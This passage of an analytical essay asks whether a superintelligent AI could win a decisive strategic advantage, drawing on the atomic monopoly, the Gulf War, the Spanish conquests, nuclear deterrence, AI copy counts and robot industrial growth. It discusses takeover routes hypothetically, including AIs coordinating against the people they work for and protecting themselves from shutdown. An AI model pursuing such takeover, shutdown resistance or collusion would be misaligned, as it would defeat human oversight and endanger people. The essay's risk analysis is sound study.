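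Researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported at the same time that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and argued in 2024 that none of the products was new. They thought that in about two thirds of cases the robot had probably made a known compound in which different kinds of atom share the same sites at random. The calculations had placed each kind of atom at its own sites.

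Chemists have long known that heat favours random mixing, so a more careful designer could have allowed for it. The dispute therefore reflects how people used the predictions more than any limit on prediction. An AI that cannot inspect its products should still be wary, because even researchers who could examine theirs apparently misidentified many of them.

### Who else has the model

An accurate model gives its owner no advantage over someone who has the same one. Microsoft has released Skala for anyone to download. Less than a year and a half after Skala first appeared, *ROSE* (2026) described a competing network. When the competitor's developers trained both networks on the same data, theirs had an average error of 1.34 to 1.41 kcal/mol on the 55 sets of tests, compared with 1.85 for Skala.

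If useful models keep spreading this quickly, human engineers will enter each newly predictable region soon after an AI does, and premise 2 will become true there again. But a superintelligent AI could keep its models secret and search a region thoroughly before anyone else could. Its gain would depend on how far its models were ahead of the best ones available to others, and for how long. Those others would probably be using advanced AI too, so its lead over rival AIs could matter more than its lead over human scientists.

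## What makes an advantage decisive

An AI that kept its best models secret could get years ahead of its rivals in some branch of engineering. Whether such a lead would refute premise 3 depends on how large an advantage must be to count as decisive. Bostrom set a very high bar in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a decisive advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. The words "and other", which Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) also quotes, mean that the lead need not be purely technical.

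The definition concerns ability, so an actor that could take over the world but chooses not to still has a decisive advantage. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be good enough now.

People often use "decisive advantage" for weaker things. Electric power changed nearly every industry, but dozens of countries soon had it, and no country came to rule the others by having it first. The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces for decades and still cannot dictate policy to Russia. Several countries have enough nuclear weapons to kill many millions of people in a day, but using them would not let those countries rule the survivors, and their own cities might be destroyed too.

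An AI could cause a catastrophe without ever having a decisive strategic advantage, for example if it killed most of humanity but wrecked its own power supply in the process. So premise 3 could be true as stated even if predictable technology is extremely dangerous.

How much a technical lead is worth also depends on how long it lasts, how quickly rivals can copy or counter it, whether the holder is willing to use it, and whether opponents can retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy, a security researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the critical comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into a usable advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. Even a six-month lead could be enough if the holder can build and deploy what it has invented in three months, but a lead that ends before deployment is worth little, however long it is.

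### Small gains that multiply

An advantage can come from a single invention or from many changes together. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* treats the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" and a broad shift in the balance of power as separate problems. The shift could happen as armed forces adopt AI throughout their work.

A simple model of battle shows how ordinary improvements can add up. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester assumed that each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

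dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA,

where A and B are the numbers still fighting, and a and b measure how effective one fighter on each side is. If the sides start with equal numbers and the better side, A, fights until the other is gone, a fraction √(1 − b/a) of it survives. The table shows what happens when A has one or more independent improvements, each of which makes its fighters 20% more effective.

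| Improvements of 20% | Total advantage in effectiveness | Losses of the better side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 59% |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 23% |
| 10 | 6.2 times | 8% |

Gains do not always multiply like this, since a faster-firing gun does not help a soldier who has run out of ammunition. Real armies also hide, retreat and surrender. But the model shows why a sceptic cannot establish premise 3 by examining possible inventions one at a time and finding each insufficient.

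### Four years with the only atomic bombs

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that experts and officials regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence to the early nuclear age, including this monopoly, but calls the analogy imperfect.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not allow the United States to dominate the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The Americans got around the blockade by flying in food and coal.

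One explanation is that American leaders were unwilling to use their nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says that they did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want to start another war. If that were the whole explanation, the United States might have had a decisive advantage and chosen not to use it, and we could learn little from its monopoly about a less scrupulous AI.

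However, the Americans also had very few bombs. According to declassified government figures, the stockpile was two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In 1949 a committee under Air Force general Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. But it did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had already lost about 27 million people in the Second World War without surrendering.

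A more aggressive government would have built bombs faster. In August 1945 the project's managers expected to produce about three a month that autumn, but production slowed once the war ended. At three a month, the stockpile would have reached about 120 by the end of 1948, slightly fewer than in the plan that Harmon's committee studied. A country preparing for war could probably have built them faster than that, and it could have kept bombing. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought for a time that the threat of war might be enough to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy. Nobody can be sure he was wrong, but the Harmon report is good evidence that the bomb was not decisive in the numbers that existed.

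The lead was also shorter than the Americans expected. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied so much detail about the American plutonium bomb that the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy.

The American atomic monopoly is the best historical support for premise 3. The atomic bomb was probably the largest sudden increase in destructive power in history, yet four years as its only owner did not give the United States a decisive advantage. But the United States mainly lacked bombs and aircraft, and making more of either required no further invention. If it could have made a thousand bombs in 1946, it would have been in a much stronger position.

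### A lopsided war in the desert

In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then drove them out of Kuwait in about 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost about 240 people in combat. The political scientist Stephen Biddle calculated in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that this was fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its very successful 1967 war.

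Many people at the time credited new technology, such as precision weapons and sights that let tank crews see heat through darkness and blowing sand. Biddle argued that technology alone could not explain the result. Thousands of Iraqi armoured vehicles had survived the bombing, and some Republican Guard units stood and fought. US Marines with much older tanks also had very low losses. Biddle thought new technology had made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. For example, many Iraqi crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles would not stop an American shell, and gunners could see from them where to aim.

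To test this, Biddle used computer simulations of the tank battle of 73 Easting. When the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly, American losses rose sharply even though the Americans kept all their equipment. American losses also rose when the Iraqis made the same mistakes as in the real battle but the Americans lacked their most advanced equipment.

Critics replied in the same journal the following year. Some thought Biddle underrated the air campaign, which had worn down the Iraqis' supplies and their will to fight before the ground war began. Others objected to drawing such a broad conclusion from one battle and a set of simulations. Daryl Press doubted that the coalition had needed both its advantages at once to win with so few losses. These are reasonable objections to Biddle's exact explanation, but most participants in the debate would agree that the coalition had a large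 advantage in both skill and technology.

If Biddle is right, a superintelligent AI's skill would let it use a modest technical lead well and notice mistakes that human commanders miss. But it would gain much less against an opponent who made few mistakes. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence would take significant losses getting through a well-prepared defence, whichever route it chose. Weisiger adds that capable opponents learn to be unpredictable, so the best available plan is often a gamble. Germany's plan to defeat France in 1940 worked, but its army might have been surrounded if the French and British had understood the plan sooner.

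The Gulf War also did not give the coalition control of Iraq. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, partly because the coalition had aimed only to free Kuwait. American forces removed him quickly in 2003, but then could not impose the kind of government they wanted. Weisiger notes that this failure, like the one in Afghanistan, was not due to a lack of military capacity. An AI would face the same difficulty if its goal were to rule obedient human subjects, but not if its goal were only to get people out of its way.

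### A few hundred Spaniards

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he had destroyed the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used these cases of a small group taking over a much larger society in a 2020 LessWrong post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argued that a modest technical lead could be enough for an AI to take over if it was also better at strategy and diplomacy and could play local factions against each other.

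The usual reply is that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler and much of the population. The order of events partly supports this reply. Cortés had entered the city and taken the previous ruler prisoner before the epidemic, but the inhabitants then drove him out, and he lost hundreds of men. He took the city in 1521, after the epidemic, with tens of thousands of local allies. In Peru, a civil war had divided the Incas shortly before Pizarro arrived, and an epidemic may have started it by killing the old emperor.

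Kokotajlo's third case is a partial answer. In a few years around 1510, Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports on the Indian Ocean for Portugal. His opponents had guns and were not especially vulnerable to European diseases. But he conquered ports and sea routes and left the large inland states alone, and his attack on Aden failed.

The local allies are a weaker objection, because the Spaniards' advantage worked partly by winning them allies. The Tlaxcalans, long enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés and saw what his horses and steel could do before they joined him. The technology also still mattered once it was familiar. In 1536 a huge Inca army besieged about 200 Spaniards and their allies in Cusco for months and could not defeat them.

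Cortés and Pizarro, however, are a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed, because successful expeditions are much more likely to be remembered. Fewer people remember Pánfilo de Narváez, who led about 300 men inland through Florida in 1528. Four of them survived.

The conquests are evidence against a strict reading of premise 3, since none of the Spaniards' weapons was nearly as far ahead of its rivals as the atomic bomb was. Bostrom's definition includes "other advantages", and with enough of them a modest invention can be decisive. But the Spaniards' opponents had never seen a horse, could not quickly copy steel weapons, and could not strike back at Spain. An AI's main opponents today would have much of the same scientific literature, advanced AI of their own and, in several cases, nuclear weapons.

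### Could advanced AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer it with a devastating one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak country that cares enough can outbid a strong one.

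North Korea is the standard example. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output but little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes. If an economic lead that large does not let them control one small country, a better factory or a faster aircraft will not bring control over Russia or China.

To escape this limit, an attacker would need to either destroy all of an opponent's nuclear forces at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even for a superintelligence. Suppose an opponent has 300 weapons and the attacker has an independent chance of destroying each one.

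| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 300 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 3 |
| 99.9% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 99.99% | 97% | 0.03 |

Even the last row leaves a 3% risk of retaliation, and it omits a larger risk because it assumes that each weapon's survival is independent. If the opponent's decoys fool the attacker's whole method, many weapons could survive together. Such an attack would be the hardest kind of one-shot design, because nobody could rehearse it against the real target and the opponent would keep changing that target. Fearon doubts that an AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. Many countermeasures are also cheap and simple, so the opponent would not need equally good AI to use them.

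Winter-Levy describes a second school of strategists, long influential in American policy, who don't think an attacker needs near-certainty, because they see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On their view, an AI that could reduce retaliation to a few weapons would already make its owner's threats more believable. How much damage is acceptable is a political question that calculations about technology can't settle.

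Pimpale (2026) challenges Fearon most directly, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming attack is physically possible but has been too expensive to carry out. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the competition. Pimpale suggests that AI could reverse this by automating most of the intellectual work in designing and making military equipment. If an interceptor cost $100,000, it would be cheaper than the missile it stops.

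That example needs a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall for the mid-2030s, which would only make an interceptor cost as much as the missile it stops. Even a tenfold fall looks demanding, given Pimpale's own figures for two rocket launch companies. If AI eliminated all their spending on research and administration, 31% to 51% of their costs would remain, so the total would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale replies that much of the remainder is also office work, and that office work inflates the price of components too. For example, an instrument that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. It is plausible that AI would lower these costs, but Pimpale's figures are far from enough to show that a rival's deterrent would fail.

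Pimpale's argument is still important here because it doesn't depend on exotic physics. The proposed equipment is satellites, missiles and interceptors, mostly of kinds that governments have considered before. If Pimpale is right, premise 3 could fail because technology that engineers already understand gets cheaper.

Speed could matter more than price. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because military technology improved in steps small enough for the other side to answer. A superintelligence might take many such steps at once. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that turning a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival would take two to five years. The United States' nuclear monopoly lasted only four. A rival could see thousands of new satellites being launched and would have time to respond,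 but Winter-Levy warns that better analysis of data a country already collects might be nearly invisible from outside.

The holder of an advantage might also choose not to use it. On a Forethought podcast, one researcher expected the United States to build the means to break deterrence from space but not use them. That would repeat what it did in the 1940s, though a rival could not safely count on such restraint.

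Another proposal is for the country that leads in AI to outgrow all the others without going to war. Forethought considers this and finds that the best objection is that followers can copy inventions the leader had to work for. It concludes that a leader would probably need a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading to other countries. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks will become much rarer once AIs do the research and few people know anything worth stealing. That seems likely for software and designs, but a rival can still buy a robot and take it apart. And if North Korea is any guide, even a vastly richer country might have to leave its nuclear-armed rivals alone.

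Nearly all of this analysis is about states, and it may not apply to an AI acting for itself. Deterrence works by threatening something the opponent values. An AI with copies in many countries has no capital city to lose, and it might not care how many people died in a nuclear war. It would care about power stations and chip factories, at least until it could build and protect its own. Nuclear weapons could therefore deter the AI while it depended on human industry, but much less afterwards.

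### How high the bar has to be

Premise 3 is false if "decisive" means only that an invention changes the world, and it becomes more plausible as the required advantage grows.

| What the advantage must allow | Is premise 3 plausible? | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming an economy | No | Rockets, which led to satellites |
| Killing millions of people | No | The uranium bomb, used without a full test |
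| Defeating a large army without nuclear weapons at little cost | Probably not | The Gulf War |
| Controlling nuclear-armed states | Yes, against rivals who have time to adapt | North Korea; the difficulty of a disarming attack |
| Dominating the whole world | Yes, for the same reason | The American nuclear monopoly |

The last two judgements assume that the holder builds at roughly the speed and cost of human industry. The Americans of 1946 had a working bomb but no way to make hundreds before anyone else caught up. A superintelligence that could expand production that quickly might turn designs from the top half of the table into an advantage that belongs at the bottom.

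## Speed, numbers and coordination with existing technology

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology or something at least as powerful, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They write in *If Anyone Builds It* that its takeover scenario deliberately leaves out any general ability to build things atom by atom. They think humanity would lose even if no technology could give the AI an immediate win.

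This reply avoids the sceptical argument, because an AI that invents nothing has no untried designs to predict. Such an AI would have to win with technology that people also have, by thinking faster, running very many copies of itself, or getting those copies to work together better than people do.

### Faster thought

Yudkowsky and Soares believe a machine superintelligence running on existing hardware could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than a human. At that speed, it would have 27 years of thinking time while its opponents spent a day deciding what to do.

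But fast thought speeds up only the part of a job that consists of thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction f of the time, and the AI does it s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If thinking is 10,000 times faster (s = 10,000), a job that is 99.9% thinking gets done about 900 times faster, while one that is half thinking and half waiting for concrete to set gets done only twice as fast. Speed therefore gives an AI its biggest advantage in work like software, finance and planning, and a much smaller one in making physical things.

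### Several hundred million workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity by outnumbering it. His essay, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computers that did the training could then run the system for

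10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies working for a year each. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one, and would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and rent more computers, which could soon bring their number into the billions.

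The estimate depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. If each needed a hundred times more, there would be three million copies, the size of a large company's workforce rather than a rival civilisation. However, Karnofsky notes that the central assumptions in the forecast he drew on would give an even higher number than his, because they also raise the amount of computation used in training. Running copies faster also reduces how many can run on the same hardware. Computers that could run 300 million copies at human speed could run at most about 30,000 at 10,000 times human speed.

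An obvious objection is that these workers have no bodies and people could switch off their computers. Karnofsky replies that we would be right to worry if a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet tried to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way to protect itself from shutdown, though he calls his account of how this might happen speculative. The comparison makes the danger easier to take seriously, but it leaves out the AIs' dependence on our power stations.

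### Copies that share knowledge and aims

People take about twenty years to raise and train, and each has to learn a trade separately, whereas a copy of an AI has all the original's skills immediately. If the copies also had the same aims, they would save much of the effort that human organisations spend on bargaining, supervision and office politics.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates how much better organisation could raise output without new machines. In its scenario, AIs direct human workers, who wear phones with cameras and microphones so that they can get advice as they work. This could double the average worker's output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the mean. Better management could triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. Moving many office workers to manual work could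 double output again. Together these gains come to roughly tenfold.

That is probably too high. The factors overlap, since good firms tend to hire good workers, and some firms are more productive because they own better machines, which advice would not provide. But even a threefold gain would be very large for a change that needs no hardware beyond phones.

Sharing everything also has a drawback, because copies with the same beliefs share the same mistakes. If one copy misjudges how a government will react, the others probably will too, and consulting a million of them won't reveal the shared error.

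Identical training also doesn't guarantee identical aims. Two copies of the same model could work for opposite sides in a lawsuit, each trying to win for its own client. Karnofsky assumes, rather than argues, that AIs would cooperate with one another against people, so that he can ask what would happen next. His conclusion is therefore only as likely as that assumption. As he says, AIs could easily communicate by email, but it is much less clear that they would want the same thing.

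### How fast could factories copy themselves?

Copies of an AI can't replace physical equipment such as power stations and aircraft, however many copies there are. A company can start millions of copies of a new AI almost immediately, but Forethought expects that producing millions of robots would take years, even after somebody designs a perfect one. So the AI's advantage depends heavily on how quickly robots and factories could make more robots and factories.

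Damon Binder, a physicist at Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), has made the most detailed estimates. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that AI can do the mental work humans do at a competitive price and can also operate robots. He uses US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. From these tables, he estimates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if robots and computers replaced every worker and everything it made were reinvested.

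The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of posts, adds the main costs one at a time. Each row in the table below also includes the costs in the rows above it. Every plant runs around the clock except for normal maintenance. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate.

| Cost added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 10 months |
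| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice the equipment for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Goods and services for people | 0.32 | 26 months |

The calculation uses 2017 production methods, so the only inventions it requires are the AI and the robots. Buying the robots barely slows growth because each would soon pay for itself. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces $30 of labour an hour does so in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

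Today's economy could not start growing this fast, because it makes too few machines. Machinery is about 1% of US output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, under plausible assumptions, the first doubling of output from power companies and other utilities would take four or five years. With half of output saved and a six-month construction delay, the second doubling would take another 2.3 years. Robots would go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

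Forethought reached a similar figure, about a year for the number of robots to double the first time, by two cruder methods. One compared the value of factories' equipment with the value the factories add each year, and the other estimated how soon a robot could earn the cost of building another. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest the first method. But the economists Trammell and Korinek also find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could replicate themselves, even if people still did all the research.

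### Would later doublings be faster?

Forethought expects growth to speed up as manufacturers learn. In many industries, costs halve after a fixed number of doublings in cumulative production. Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

Suppose it takes three doublings, and that the first three take a year each. The next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. The total time is

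3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years,

however many doublings there are. Physical limits would stop this long before the sixth year, but the robot population would already have grown about 4,000-fold after 5.6 years. The weak point is that these learning curves come from industries whose costs fell over decades, partly because of research done elsewhere. Ten doublings in five years might teach manufacturers less than ten doublings in fifty.

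Forethought guessed at the final speed by looking at animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests a limit of days or weeks. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI call this kind of comparison weak evidence because nobody knows whether it applies to AI. In July 2026, they complained more broadly that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult particular technologies are to build.

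They propose exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. For example, one could ask how much sooner molecular nanotechnology would arrive with many AIs that matched human abilities and worked at human speed, or a hundred times faster. They also suggest imagining a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts. If these could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, people would at least know which extra abilities a more optimistic forecast depends on.

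The complaint seems fair, and it applies to sceptics such as titotal as well as to enthusiasts. Denain and Ho could think of only one person, Binder, who had publicly done the kind of work they wanted, in a study of solar power.

### A solar panel that lasts one year

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder examines how quickly an energy system could produce the energy needed to build a copy of itself. This matters because energy is one of the slowest parts of an economy to expand. Today's silicon solar panels take about a year to produce that much energy, mainly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for decades.

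If a fleet of solar panels doubles every 16 days, panels more than a year old make up less than a millionth of it, so there is little benefit in making them last longer. Binder therefore designs everything to last one year and uses as little material as possible. His panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre and resembles the plastic film that farmers lay over soil. Robots roll it out and staple it to the ground. Batteries store energy for the night by turning iron ore into iron, then release it by letting the iron rust. Aluminium cables carry the power 1,000 kilometres.

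This system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Its doubling time is 16 days when the energy needed to build the factories and the time each step takes are included. Across four versions of the design, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain loses twelve days to transport and waiting.

The result assumes plentiful robot labour and depends on several unproven parts. The panel uses two thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very strongly, and nobody yet makes such cells on a large scale. Researchers have shown that the battery's catalyst works for hundreds of hours, but it has to last for more than 8,000. Engineers normally have to test how thin films and catalysts wear out over a year, so parts of the fast design lie in an imprecise regime. Binder offers a fallback for the catalyst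 that would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%, but he offers no similar fallback for the perovskite.

The 16-day figure is also a limit for energy alone. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but says vehicles, robots and chips need much longer supply chains and might be slower. So there is a fairly detailed case that a robot economy could double in a year or two with existing methods, but only a partial case for doubling in a month.

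### Starting with 1% of the world's output

Suppose a producer with 1% of world output doubles every year, while everyone else's output grows by 3% a year. It catches up with the rest of the world combined after t years, where

0.01 × 2^t = 0.99 × 1.03^t.

This gives t = ln 99 / (ln 2 − ln 1.03), or about 7 years. The table shows how the answer changes with the doubling time and with a smaller start.

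| Doubling time | Starting with 1% | Starting with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 32 years | 48 years |
| 2 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| 1 year | 6.9 years | 10.4 years |
| 1 month | 6.7 months | 10 months |

Starting at a tenth of the size adds only about three and a half doublings at the faster rates. The doubling time matters far more, so the difference between Binder's two estimates is very important.

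This result depends mostly on the assumption that everyone else carries on as before. If rivals also began to double every year after watching for two years, the producer would have about 4% of world output and would stop gaining on them. A small producer growing at that speed needs its lead to last most of a decade. A country that starts level with its rival is in a much better position because, as Binder points out, a two-year head start would give it four times the rival's production.

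With monthly doubling, rivals would have about half a year to react, and most governments take longer than that to approve a factory. Even then, matching the world's output would not necessarily let the AI rule the world. Far richer countries do not control North Korea, for example.

### What could interrupt the doubling

Binder estimates that over the first few doublings, as mining companies turned to poorer deposits, they would need two or three times as much equipment per tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc, and about one and a half times as much per tonne of iron. This would hardly slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output.

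Oil is harder, because building a fourfold larger economy with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half, before counting delays and consumption. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, but also noted that companies can already make oil from coal or gas, so the estimate has errors in both directions.

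The one-year solar design needs some rarer elements, including the iodine and caesium in its perovskite. Known reserves of these two would run out at roughly 60 or 70 terawatts, less than two doublings above the world's present 18. Manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks a panel without caesium should be possible. But these would be new designs, and someone would have to make them work in time.

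Land sets a firmer limit. Binder's panels deliver an average of about 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place, so 18 terawatts would take at least 450,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of California. Covering all the land on Earth would give about 6,000 terawatts, which is only eight more doublings, or about four months at 16 days each. Growth this fast could not last long, but eight doublings would make the economy 256 times as large.

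Binder worries more about chip plants because he finds them hard to analyse from basic physics. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which robots do everything from mining the materials to running the plants. But one Dutch company, ASML, currently makes nearly all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and its suppliers have spent decades developing the parts. An input-output table records what this equipment costs but not how hard it would be for others to make. An AI cut off from the existing suppliers might need years to replace them, and it would need chips to run copies of itself as well as its robots.

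Permits and construction times slow growth but don't stop it. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. In Binder's model, if every building tied up resources for two years before becoming useful, the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 17. An outright ban could stop growth, but Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain because any country that allowed the robots would soon be vastly richer. That may be true when governments compete, but an AI acting alone would still need permission from one of them.

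### Robots in late 2026

All these estimates depend on robots being able to do skilled physical work, which most robots in 2026 cannot do. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59% of them in China. The total had slightly more than doubled in seven years. The federation expects yearly installations to rise only to 806,000 by 2029, so it evidently assumes no industrial explosion.

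The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a very low base, although nobody knows exactly how many there are. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 shipped worldwide, and more than 30,000 shipped by Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives nearly 25,000, over five times as many as a year earlier. An industry official quoted in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) put China's shipments above 40,000.

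Companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months, by one of the lower counts. If shipments reach about 50,000 for the whole year and keep growing fivefold each year, they will pass ten million a year in a little over three years. That would roughly match Binder's forecast for a world with fully capable AI, but growth from a small base rarely continues at the same rate.

The robots' tasks matter more than their number. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots serving people in parks, shops and other public places. In factories, leading manufacturers are still using humanoids on trial lines. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 by September. It told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that making a prototype, designing for mass production and setting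 up supply chains are entirely separate challenges.

Robots have also begun to build solar farms. Notebookcheck reports that a robot called Maximo has installed 100 megawatts of panels in California and roughly halves the labour time. Each robot still needs two operators. The panels installed so far supply about a millionth of the world's average power use.

Binder answers that control has held robots back more than hardware has. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. If a person can do skilled work through a crude gripper, a good enough AI should be able to as well. This is a strong argument that existing machines can do the job, but weaker evidence about cost and reliability, because people use remote manipulators mainly where nobody can safely go, and will accept slow work there.

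### Slow adoption and human institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Electricity is one of their main examples. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rearranged the buildings and the work around them. They expect people to be especially slow to hand decisions to AI where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

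Binder replies that AI workers would be more like skilled immigrants than like motors, because they could fit into existing workplaces. He adds that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. He says slow adoption would, at worst, delay an industrial explosion by a few years.

Binder may be right about that, but he is asking whether rapid growth will happen at all, whereas premise 3 concerns whether anyone gets decisively ahead. A delay of a few years would give rivals time to copy the leader, and the 1% producer can't get decisively ahead if they do. On the other hand, Narayanan and Kapoor's examples involve people changing how they already work. There are no old habits to change in a new factory with no human employees, although its owner still has to buy land, machines and electricity from people who do have habits to change.

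A related objection is that growth depends on the tasks machines cannot do. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that US private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Productivity growth here means growth in output that more workers and more equipment do not explain.

Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, those doing the other nineteen could switch to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That works for a society that wants the growth and can retrain its people, but not for an AI opposed by most of humanity, which could not count on having the whole workforce.

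*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive and that explosive growth is plausible, but that high confidence is unwarranted. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. A reader who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables assume that nearly everything is reinvested in machines and show how fast the economy would then grow.

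### Rivals who can see it coming

Many companies and governments would probably have similar AIs and could use them to watch and resist a leader. Karnofsky accepts that this balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new weapons. He thinks it fails if the AIs on all sides would rather cooperate with each other than with the people they work for. But if the AIs mostly do as their owners ask, the leader faces opponents with the same speed, numbers and coordination, and its advantage shrinks to the difference in hardware.

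Industrial growth is also very hard to hide. Generating even 1% of today's world power would take about 4,500 square kilometres of Binder's panels, along with mines, cables and factories, and any commercial satellite could photograph the panels. Many AI copies would be easier to conceal, since a data centre looks much the same whatever its computers are doing.

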